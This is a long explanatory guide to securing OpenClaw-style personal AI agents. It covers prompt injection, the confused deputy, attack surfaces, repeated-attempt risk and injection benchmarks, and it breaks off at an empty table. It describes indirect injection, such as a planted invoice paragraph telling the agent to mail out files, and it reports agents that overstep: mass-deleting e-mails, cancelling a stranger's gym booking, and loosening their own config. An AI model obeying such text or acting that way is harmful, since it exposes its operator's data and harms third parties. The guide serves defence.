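# Securing a personal AI agent that can run commands and read files: who can reach it, and how to limit that to one trusted operator

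## What a personal agent is and how a message becomes a command

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to act on one person's behalf. It runs on that person's computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It carries them out by running commands, reading and writing files, controlling a web browser and sending messages. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source project that dates from November 2025.

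The operator is the person who configures the agent and whose instructions it should follow. A sender is anyone, including the operator, whose message can trigger the agent. On a well-secured personal agent, the operator is the only sender. Many problems with these systems begin when someone else becomes a sender and nobody notices.

An ordinary chatbot takes in text and returns text. An agent differs mainly in having tools, which are actions the model can request from the software around it. In February, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, asked his OpenClaw installation to list its tools. It listed tools for editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser and running shell commands. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and a program that can issue one can do nearly anything the user account can do.

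Memory is another difference. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to store earlier information and supply it again. OpenClaw stores it in plain-text Markdown files and a SQLite database, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep. A session is the stored conversation that the model receives when it handles a new message. Memory lets an agent continue last week's task, but a hostile instruction stored last week can also take effect today. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this danger to the way stored sessions carry content across time, channels and users.

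An agent can also start a turn on a schedule, without receiving a message, so it may well run while the operator is asleep. OpenClaw used to call these scheduled turns heartbeats and ran them every 30 minutes by default in most setups. In a later design, OpenClaw creates a "Proactive check" job during setup. The job runs in the agent's main conversation, also every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. Both descriptions come from undated documentation.

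Finally, the agent stays connected to its channels all day. A channel is any route by which text reaches or leaves the agent, such as a WhatsApp account, a Slack workspace or an e-mail inbox. Unlike a chatbot in a browser tab, which is behind its user's login, a personal agent is in the same apps that colleagues, relatives and strangers use to send messages.

### OpenClaw's short history

Peter Steinberger, a developer known for his iOS tools, started OpenClaw in November 2025. Willison traced the project's front page through its version records and found that it began on 24 November as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, became CLAWDIS in December, and took the name Clawdbot only in January 2026. Most accounts, including *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), give Clawdbot as the first name. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot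 on 27 January, after Anthropic objected that "Clawdbot" resembled the name of its model Claude, and OpenClaw on 30 January. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that the project would pass to an independent foundation. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. TechSpot counted more than 16,000 merged code changes in it, roughly half of all those ever merged into the project. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported changes to how the program stores sessions and lets people share them. Because the program changes this quickly, a description written in the spring can be wrong by the autumn.

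### The path of one message

Suppose the operator sends a Telegram message that says "Find the unpaid invoices in my Documents folder." Ordinary code carries out every step below except the one marked "model". The sequence draws on the architecture that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed from the source code, and on two pages of OpenClaw's documentation, *Agent loop* and *Messages*.

1. Delivery (code). Telegram passes the message to the adapter, which is the code that connects one messaging platform to the agent. Either the adapter keeps asking for new messages, or the platform sends a webhook, an automatic web request that announces an event.
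2. Sender check (code). The adapter compares the sender's identity with an allowlist, a list of permitted identities. A sender who fails the check gets no further.
3. Routing (code). The message goes to the gateway, the always-running process that receives messages, runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. The gateway picks the session, discards duplicates and queues the message if the agent is already busy there. The session's identifier selects a conversation and proves nothing about who is writing.
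4. Assembly (code). The software puts together one long text for the model: standing instructions, the contents of memory files, descriptions of installed skills (reusable instruction files that extend the agent), the earlier conversation and the new message. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model has no other access to its history or its capabilities.
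5. Choice (model). The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. Here it would probably request a listing of the Documents folder.
6. Execution (code). The software checks that the request has the right format and that the configured policy permits it, then runs it. The result joins the text from step 4 and the model runs again, perhaps to open each invoice. Choice and execution alternate until the model returns an answer in place of a request.
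7. Reply (code). The answer goes back out through the adapter, and the software saves the exchange in the session.

The checks at step 6 cover the form of a request and whether it is permitted, but not its purpose. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, if the model requests a permitted command for a bad reason, the software has no way to tell it from one that the operator wanted. The permissions can also be broad: as of September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run by default on the gateway's own machine without anyone's approval.

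This can go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a gym class. The agent had found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. All of its requests were presumably well-formed.

Code enforcement also fails. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway's connections, 119 the channel adapters, and only 11 the text that the model receives. That last figure is weak evidence that the model is safe. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as they stood in September 2026, the maintainers close a report without action if it shows only that hostile text steered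 the model and no access check, policy or sandbox failed. If they applied a similar rule in the spring, the count reflects what qualifies as an advisory more than how often the model is misled. Model faults are also harder to fix, because a programmer can repair a broken sender check for every later message but can't patch a model's judgement that way.

OpenClaw therefore asks, when it compares agents, whether the software enforces a policy or the policy is only written in the standing instructions. Willison recorded a case from February 2026 in which Summer Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older conversation to make room. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting e-mails. She typed "stop" from her phone several times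 without effect and had to run to the computer. The requirement to wait had existed only in the conversation. If the mail tool had lacked a delete function, or if the software had held each deletion for her approval, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after the instruction was lost.

### Other agents of the same kind

Willison noted in February 2026 that "Claw" was becoming a general term for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, follow direct instructions and schedule their own tasks. Some are small independent programs. NanoClaw, for example, has a core of about 4,000 lines of code and runs everything in containers, which are environments isolated from the rest of the machine.

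Other agents contain OpenClaw itself. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines five from Chinese companies: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. KimiClaw, for example, forwards requests from a web page to an OpenClaw gateway, which then handles the session and the tools, so most of the path described above is the same.

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a separate program with a similar design. It has a messaging gateway, adapters and tools that can include a shell, and it treats all authorised senders within one adapter as equally trusted. This description comes from reviewers at OpenClaw, a competitor, who read the source code in August 2026 but did not attack a running system. Hermes also has scheduled turns. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring prompt that enters the conversation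 exactly as a user's message would.

The large vendors' products overlap less with this kind of agent. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* describes Claude Duet as a research preview. It checks its user's inbox and calendar every few hours, but it works in a virtual machine in the cloud, and users must approve each purchase. Users of such a service have no gateway of their own to lock down, but hostile text in the inbox is still a problem.

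### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can send the text to the agent (direct injection) or place it in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email (indirect injection).

The indirect kind bypasses the sender check. If one of the invoices in the example contains a paragraph asking AI assistants to mail the folder's contents to some address, that paragraph enters at step 6, through a legitimate file-reading call. The adapter worked correctly, since the operator did send the message. Suwansathit and colleagues call this stage of an attack Context Manipulation. They find no counterpart for it in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, because the attacker reaches the agent's tools without running any code or defeating any access control.

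The model cannot reliably ignore the paragraph in the invoice because the operator's request, the standing instructions and the invoice all reach it as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Databases once had a similar weakness, when text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Software can label the invoice as outside content, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to give the labels the right weight but doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model follows it.

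Even with better labels, it would still be hard to tell instructions from data, because operators often want the agent to act on what it reads. Someone who writes "do what my accountant asks in her last e-mail" has legitimately turned the e-mail into instructions. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction or as data depends on what the operator meant, which no one can determine from the sentence itself. Krebs on Security (2026) describes this problem when it says that agents blur the line between data and code.

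How well an agent resists attacks depends partly on its model. Wang and colleagues ran the same OpenClaw framework with two models against a set of attack tasks. Attempts to smuggle data out never succeeded with GPT-5.4-Mini but succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi-K2.5. GPT-5.4-Mini still went along with 71.4% of the reconnaissance tasks, such as probing the machine and its accounts, which look much like routine administration. The study did not specifically test indirect injection, and newer models may do better. But an operator who relies on refusals alone has protection that varies with the model and the wording of the request.

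### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is older than language models. Norm Hardy, an operating-systems programmer, described it in 1988 and used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act for them. His example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were also stored. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no right to access that file.

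The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to indicate which it was using when it wrote to a file. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler the permission for a file along with its name. A user with no right to the billing file would then have had no permission to pass.

A personal agent is a deputy on a much larger scale. The operator grants it authority once, at setup, by giving it access to a shell, files and logged-in accounts. The text that directs this authority can come from anyone, and an e-mail carries no permissions that the software could check against the requested action. Hardy's compiler had a single field in which a user could name the wrong file, but an agent takes free text, so nobody can list in advance all the requests that would misuse it.

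OpenClaw's maintainers accept that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools. They write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They recommend deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and with which tools. They leave the model for last because they assume that someone will manage to manipulate it and that the earlier decisions will have to limit the damage.

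## Why every added sender or channel increases the risk

Once an agent works, its operator usually wants more from it. They might let a partner use it for the family calendar, connect a work Slack account to save some copying, or have it sort e-mail overnight. Each addition enlarges the agent's attack surface, though it seems minor because the agent's tools stay the same. Software security researchers developed the concept of an attack surface about two decades before these agents existed.

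### What an attack surface is

An attack surface is the set of ways in which an attacker can put data into a system or get data out of it. Michael Howard of Microsoft first used the idea informally, listing 17 Windows features that attackers were likely to exploit, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing built a general measure from that list to test whether a new release of a program was more secure than the previous one. They found fault with the two usual measures. A count of known bugs leaves out undiscovered ones and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. A count of published security notices ignores how each machine is configured, which often determines whether an attack works.

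They proposed counting opportunities for attack instead, along three dimensions. Targets and enablers are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or needs to use to gain that control. Channels and protocols are the routes of communication and their rules. Access rights determine who may do what with each program and piece of data. Adding targets or channels, or granting broader rights, enlarges the attack surface.

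The result can be used to compare two similar systems that face the same threats, but it doesn't give either one an absolute score. That suits an operator, who usually wants to know whether the agent is more exposed with Slack than without it. The comparison can also show that an addition enlarges the attack surface much more on one system than on another. When Howard and colleagues measured versions of Windows, switching on Microsoft's web server dramatically enlarged the surface of Windows NT 4.0 but only marginally enlarged that of Windows Server 2003.

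*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) later made the definition more exact. It defines the attack surface as a program's entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items. Entry points are the functions that receive data from outside, and exit points are the functions that send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach the program. An untrusted data item is something, such as a file, that persists between runs and that both the program and the attacker can access, so an attacker can write something today that the program reads next week.

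A personal agent has many entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items. The adapter code that receives a WhatsApp message is an entry point, and so is the code that opens a web page. The code that sends a reply is an exit point. The WhatsApp connection is a channel. The agent's memory files, its stored sessions and any shared folder it reads are untrusted data items once someone else can influence their contents.

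Manadhata and colleagues also warn against just counting these things, because some matter more than others. They weight each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to access it. A function that runs with administrator rights gets a higher weight than one that runs without them. They use a channel's protocol to estimate the possible damage, since some protocols accept any data and others accept only restricted forms.

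That estimate works poorly for language models. An attacker only needs to send ordinary text, and the same tools are usually behind every channel that carries it. The possible damage is therefore about the same for each channel, and the main difference is how much effort an attack takes. Anyone can write to a public e-mail address, but a chat account that accepts only one verified person is much harder for an attacker to use.

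According to Manadhata and colleagues, a larger attack surface means that an attacker can exploit a program's existing flaws with less effort or to worse effect. It does not prove that the program has more flaws. They checked their method with a survey of twenty system administrators and two years of Microsoft security bulletins, and applied it to mail and file-transfer servers. Their reasoning about effort and damage also applies to an agent, though their numbers probably don't.

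### Everyone who can write to the agent shares its tools

Suppose the operator adds his sister to the allowlist so that she can ask about the family calendar. This gives her access to the agent, which can also read his tax returns and run shell commands. Unless he restricts the tools the agent can use for her messages, only the model's judgement would stop it from sharing the tax returns if she asked for them.

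OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, and everyone inside that boundary is equally entitled to use the agent's powers. The boundary can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. For people who don't trust one another, OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts. As of September 2026, an operator can assign named roles to teammates, but the maintainers describe these roles as collaboration guardrails, not isolation.

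The shared authority extends to old conversations. As of the same month, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can by default list, read and search the sessions of every agent on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. The sister's question could therefore lead the agent to something her brother discussed with it in March. The maintainers will not accept a report of this default alone as a vulnerability, because everyone on the gateway should already trust everyone else. An operator can change the setting to restrict this access.

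A new sender can do harm without meaning to. She adds another phone that someone can steal and another chat account that someone can take over. She may forward a message containing hostile text for the agent to summarise, or make a reasonable request that the operator would have refused.

Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a difference between what a system should do and what it actually does, and one common cause is an action with too weak a precondition. An agent should run a command only if the operator wants it to run, but the software can only check that a permitted sender wrote the message and that the policy allows the command. When the operator is the only sender, a command that passes these checks is almost always one he wants, unless it came from hostile text in a file or web page. Each person he adds can send commands that pass the checks but that he doesn't want run.

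### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

Even if a model resists nearly every manipulation, more senders mean more attempts. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If, for illustration, each attempt has a probability p of 0.5% of succeeding, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 39.4% chance in 100. After 139 attempts, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded.

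Each added sender can increase n, the number of attempts. If one person makes ten attempts, the risk is 4.9%; if ten people each make ten, it is 39.4%. A model that is ten times as resistant (p = 0.05%) offsets only a tenfold increase in attempts, so the risk reaches 39.4% again after 1,000. Someone can send 1,000 messages to an open e-mail address at almost no cost.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when an attacker repeats the same message, because a model that has refused a message once will often refuse it again. It also overstates the risk when some goals are easy for an attacker and others are close to impossible. Suppose one kind of attack in ten works on 5% of attempts and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but if an attacker picks one kind at random and tries it 100 times,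 the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, compared with the 39.4% the formula gives.

Published tests show this effect. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured how often at least one attack got through within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results for an Anthropic model released in November 2025, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports them for two later models. The last column below shows the formula's result for each model's single-attempt rate.

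| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

In every row the measured figure is below the calculated one, and the gap is widest at 100 attempts. Even so, repeated attempts raised the risk about tenfold for the two newer models.

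Attackers who adapt have the opposite effect. Someone who sees the agent refuse can reword the message, so p rises from one attempt to the next. A sender who gets replies is therefore more dangerous than a stranger whose e-mail the agent reads without replying. Anyone can also practise an attack in private by installing OpenClaw, connecting it to the model the target probably uses and trying messages until one works. The target's agent then receives only that last message, and its chance of success may be far higher than any benchmark average.

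Operators can use the formula as a rough guide to the direction and size of the effect, but not to forecast the risk for a particular agent.

### More code that can fail

Adding a channel also enables more code, and some of that code will contain flaws unrelated to the model. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University, who examined 470 advisories (published notices of security flaws) for OpenClaw. They classified each advisory by the part of OpenClaw where the flaw occurs and, separately, by the technique an attacker would use. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the repair to find which assumption was wrong. They also compared the full set with a snapshot of 190 advisories from February.

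| Part of the system | February 2026 | April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter for shell commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool requests | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Containers | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model receives | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
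| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

The 119 flaws in the channel category are the most relevant to an operator who is considering adding a platform. They are spread over adapters for 15 platforms, an average of about eight per adapter, though the distribution is surely uneven. The developers of each adapter had written their own code to check the sender and to verify that incoming web requests were genuine. Because the adapters shared no code for either job, developers kept making the same mistakes, and each new adapter was another chance to make them. The most common mistake was to accept a name that the sender could change as proof of identity.

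A flaw in the Matrix adapter normally can't hurt someone who has never enabled Matrix. Operators therefore control much of the attack surface that channels add, and they can reduce it by disabling channels they don't need, without understanding any of the code.

Gateway flaws can affect any installation, because every installation runs a gateway whichever channels it uses. They also account for the largest number of serious advisories, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity. Adding a channel can still make these flaws worse by giving an attacker another place to start. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each of moderate or high severity on its own, that together let a tool call by the model run arbitrary commands on the host machine. The developers had repaired each flaw in its own part of the code, and no single check had covered the whole path. When flaws combine like this,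 the danger can grow faster than the number of flaws.

The number of advisories depends on how closely people have examined the software as well as how dangerous it is. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Researchers filed another 150 in the remaining twelve days of that month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more by mid-April. Channel advisories rose from 35 to 119 between the two snapshots because more people had read the adapters' code, not because the adapters had become three times as dangerous. The filter for shell commands ranked first by number of advisories in February and third in April.

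A rival agent may have no advisories only because no one has looked for its flaws. Howard and colleagues' old objection also applies here, since a count of advisories does not show which flaws a particular installation exposes. An operator who installs updates no longer has the flaws that the developers have fixed. The paper also describes no procedure for assigning borderline cases, so neighbouring categories are probably less distinct than the percentages suggest.

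The main finding still holds. Sender checks and message handling are ordinary code, and developers repeatedly got them wrong across platforms. That is reason enough to leave an adapter switched off until it is needed.

### More ways for data to leave

Most new channels bring in text and also give the agent another place to send things. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an undated documentation page, an agent with the message tool can by default send messages outside the conversation it is answering, including to other platforms. Instructions hidden in an e-mail could therefore lead the agent to post a private file in a Slack channel.

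With five two-way channels, hostile text can arrive through any of them and data can leave through any of them, including the same one, which makes 25 pairs of source and exit. A sixth channel raises the total to 36, because it is the source in six new pairs and the exit in five others. In general, n channels give n² pairs, and adding one more creates another 2n + 1.

If each reply must stay in the conversation that prompted it, a channel's only exit is itself, and a sixth channel adds one entry-exit pair instead of 11. An attacker who writes by e-mail can at most get an answer by e-mail. OpenClaw has settings that restrict messages to the current platform or the current conversation, but the operator has to turn them on.

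Making a channel one-way also helps. If the agent can read an inbox but can't send from it, adding that inbox as a sixth channel creates five new pairs instead of 11. Many people who want an agent to sort their mail would lose little, since they prefer to send the replies themselves.

Manadhata and colleagues' warning about simple counts also applies here, because the pairs are not equally dangerous. A route from a public inbox to a public chat room is much worse than one between two private chats that only the operator can see. The count also leaves out exits other than chat channels, such as shell commands and web requests, which can carry data out even when the message tool is restricted. The 25 pairs are more useful as a list of routes to review than as a measure of risk.

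### Whether better models make this unimportant

An operator could object that these concerns apply only to earlier models. If a model almost never follows instructions in hostile text, the number of people who can send it such text hardly matters. This objection is serious, and results from summer 2026 have strengthened it.

The evidence comes mostly from system cards, developers' reports on the safety tests of a new model. In the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), attackers failed against the model's browser agents in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's broader test, the source of the 2.0% in the table above, the best model from another company was Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts.

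OpenAI has made progress as well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 99.79%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI also gave agents a simulated message board full of posts urging them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed those instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

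These numbers aren't enough to rank Opus 5 against Astra. Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two sets of attacks evidently differ. Within each comparison, though, the newer model is clearly better than its predecessor.

A result of zero could also occur by chance. Even if attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, 129 independent attempts would all fail about once in twenty such tests. An attacker may also use a method that the tests didn't include. Results can vary greatly with the setting, too. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking enabled and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1%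 with safeguards.

The route by which injected text reaches an agent may matter as much as the task. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists May 2026 results for five models on the LivePI benchmark. Success rates for injection by e-mail ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex [*Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, 2026]. Injection by group chat succeeded 100% of the time against all five models [*Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, 2026]. Over all routes combined, rates ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro [*Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, 2026].

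The evidence comes second-hand from a leaderboard, covers only 15 cases, and involves models older than Opus 5 and Astra. Still, 15 successes out of 15 would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 80%. If the pattern holds, a new channel gives attackers more attempts and can also have a much higher success rate than existing channels. An operator who relied on good results for e-mail would not expect that higher rate.

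An attacker who sends one message to 10,000 agents with a success rate of 0.2% can expect about 20 successes. The attacker doesn't need to care which agents those are, so an owner can't count on being an unattractive target. Many owners will also run something weaker than the best model, and the cheaper variants of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol in Anthropic's comparison. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

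The main weakness of the objection is that these benchmarks don't measure most of the risk an extra sender adds. They measure whether a model resists instructions from unauthorised sources. If the operator has put his sister on the allowlist, the software treats her as authorised. When she, or a thief with her phone, asks for a document, the request may look like any other from an authorised user, so even a model that resists every injection could hand the document over.

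A well-trained model doesn't make up for an adapter that mistakes a stranger for the operator. Even without prompt injection, the model can't be relied on to stay within its permissions. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution, but under the default rules about asking for confirmation, 3.0% of runs ended in an outcome such as disclosed data or an unauthorised payment. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rate in daily use is probably lower. But people who don't know how the operator has arranged his files and accounts will tend to send more ambiguous requests than he does.

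Better models have therefore greatly reduced one factor, the chance that a given piece of hostile text works. They don't change how many people can direct the tools, what flaws the adapters have, or how many ways data can get out.

### Identity first, scope next, model last

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend securing an agent in that order, and the reasons follow from the different ways in which the surface grows.

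Identity means deciding who can talk to the agent. The operator can keep an allowlist or use pairing, in which the agent ignores an unknown sender until the operator approves a code. This step comes first because ordinary code enforces it and, if correct, gives the same answer every time. It is also the only step that deals with an authorised sender whose request the model has no reason to refuse. When the agent has one intended user, this step has almost no downside because nobody who should have access loses it.

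Scope covers the groups in which the agent responds, the tools it has, the sandbox around its commands and its permissions on other devices. Narrowing it limits the damage from text that no sender check can stop, such as the hostile invoice. For example, an agent that has no way to send files can't mail the folder to anyone. Each restriction also removes a task the agent could have done. Restrictions are easier to choose once the list of senders is settled, because an agent that serves one person in one private chat rarely needs permission to write to six platforms.

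An operator should choose the model last, but the choice still matters. In Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at a rate of 2.0% against one model and 16.5% against another, and an operator who can afford the more resistant model should use it. But each published rate is an average over attacks that someone else selected, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to decide who may write to the agent or what the agent may do.

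The same order applies each time the operator adds a channel. Before connecting a work Slack account, for example, he should find out which colleagues could write to the agent there, then decide where it may send its replies and which tools it may use in response to their messages. He should consider how well the model resists hostile text in Slack only after that.

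## Listing everyone and everything that can reach the agent

The first practical step is to write an inventory of every way to reach the agent, because an operator needs to know who can already reach it before deciding who should. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook*, an undated checklist for operators about to open an agent to other people or networks, includes an inventory that covers every enabled channel, the agents that outsiders can reach, and the tools and account credentials those agents have.

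For each channel, the operator should list who can start a turn (one run of the agent, from a message to the final reply) and who can only supply text that the agent will read. The operator should also note how the software establishes identity, whether strangers can join, and what the agent can send out.

### Starting a turn and supplying text

Some people can start a turn and make the agent run, while others can only supply text that the agent reads during a turn started by another person or a timer. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* makes a similar distinction between permission to trigger the agent and the accompanying text that the model receives, such as quoted replies and earlier messages in a thread. As of September 2026, allowlists control only who can trigger the agent. By default, the model receives the accompanying text regardless of who wrote it.

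Suppose the operator's sister is in a family group but has no permission to use the agent. If he replies to one of her messages and mentions the agent, the model receives her words along with his. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, in July 2026 the software also kept messages that didn't mention the agent and supplied them later as context. An operator has to change a setting to limit the accompanying text to permitted senders.

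People who can start a turn can ask for anything the tools allow, and they usually see the answer and can try again. People who can only supply text have to get the model to treat it as an instruction, and they may never learn whether it worked. A sender check stops the first group but not the second, so the operator needs to know who is in each.

Some settings let people who would otherwise only supply text start the agent's turns. If the operator asks the agent each morning whether any mail is urgent, his correspondents only supply text. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a Gmail trigger that runs the agent when mail arrives. With that trigger on, any stranger who emails him starts a turn, although the software still labels the mail as outside content.

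### The inventory

The table below gives the inventory for OpenClaw. A paired device can be an app the operator uses to control the gateway, or a node, which is a machine that runs commands for the gateway.

| Route | Can start a turn | Can only supply text | How identity is established | Can strangers join? | What can go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Approved senders, or anyone if the channel is open | Authors of quoted or forwarded messages | Platform account ID | Only if the channel is open | Replies and, by default, messages to other chats |
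| Group chats | Permitted members, or all members if the group is open | The other members | Group ID and account ID | Yes, if someone adds them or shares a link | Replies that every member can read |
| Workplace chat | Permitted colleagues, or everyone in an open channel | Other colleagues, through threads and quotes | Workspace account and channel ID | New staff and guests | Replies and files |
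| E-mail | Nobody, or every correspondent if new mail triggers the agent | Anyone with the address | Sender's address, often easy to forge | Yes | Mail to anyone, if the agent can send |
| Calendar | Nobody, unless changes trigger the agent | Anyone who can send an invitation or edit a shared calendar | Organiser's address | Usually | Invitations, if the agent can edit |
| Web pages | Nobody | Authors, commenters and advertisers | Address of the site | Yes | Data in web requests and forms |
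| Webhooks | Anyone with the token | People whose text the calling service passes on | One shared token | If the token leaks | Replies to a chat that the caller can name |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer, with instructions from whoever created the job | Authors of whatever the job reads | No new check when the job runs | Only as authors of what it reads | Results to a chat or web address |
| Gateway port | Anyone with the token or password | Not applicable | Token, password or login proxy | If they can reach the port and have the secret | Stored conversations and settings |
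| Paired devices | Users of a paired control app | Whoever controls a node, through command results | Device key and pairing approval | Not normally without approval | Commands and data sent to the device |
| Installed skills | Nobody | The author and anyone who can edit the files | Publisher's account, at download | Through an update | Anything the agent's tools can send |
| Other agents | Agents that may message this one | Whoever can write to those agents | Agent and session names | Through the other agents' channels | Whatever those agents can send |
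| Configuration and host files | Anyone who can edit them | Not applicable | Login to the machine | If they get into the machine | Everything |

Anyone who can edit the configuration has the operator's power, even if every chat channel blocks their messages, because they can add themselves to an allowlist or turn off the sandbox. OpenClaw therefore treats anyone who can change the files in its folder as a trusted operator. That could be a relative with an administrator account on the same computer, or someone with access to a cloud drive that syncs the folder.

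The agent may also belong in that row. OpenClaw has an owner-only tool that lets the model change the gateway's settings. The developers used a hand-written list to block changes to sensitive settings, but they added new settings faster than they updated the list. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a model under an attacker's influence could then save changes that affected command execution or credential forwarding. By May 2026, according to OpenClaw, the tool refused every change outside a short list of permitted ones. That list still included the rules on whether someone has to mention the agent in a group, so a misled agent could make itself easier to trigger.

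A webhook can let people other than the intended caller reach the agent. As of May 2026, OpenClaw let the caller specify which agent to run and which chat should receive the answer, so anyone who obtained the token could choose both the instruction and where the answer went. Even a legitimate caller may pass on a stranger's words, for example from a contact form.

Skills need a row because the agent follows them as instructions. OpenClaw's undated *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* acknowledges that nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges. OpenClaw's public marketplace requires a publisher's GitHub account to be at least 14 days old, which is very weak evidence of the publisher's identity. The marketplace also scans submissions, but its maintainers admit that sufficiently novel disguises can get past the scanner. Edits to a skill file can take effect on the agent's next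 turn.

The gateway port is easy to overlook because the operator rarely uses it directly. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as of September 2026 a single port carries the gateway's live connections, web requests and control page. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. According to undated OpenClaw documentation, its container images listen more widely by default, so who can reach the port depends on how the operator installed the program.

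### A family and a workplace on one agent

Suppose an operator connects four channels to one agent: Telegram, a WhatsApp group for his family, his company's Slack workspace and his e-mail inbox. The family group has 8 people and the workspace has 60, both counts including him. On Telegram, the agent accepts messages only from him. He lets anyone in the family group message the agent, as well as anyone in a Slack channel that the whole company uses. The agent reads his inbox only when he asks.

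| Channel | Can start a turn | People added to the count | Can only supply text |
|---|---|---|---|
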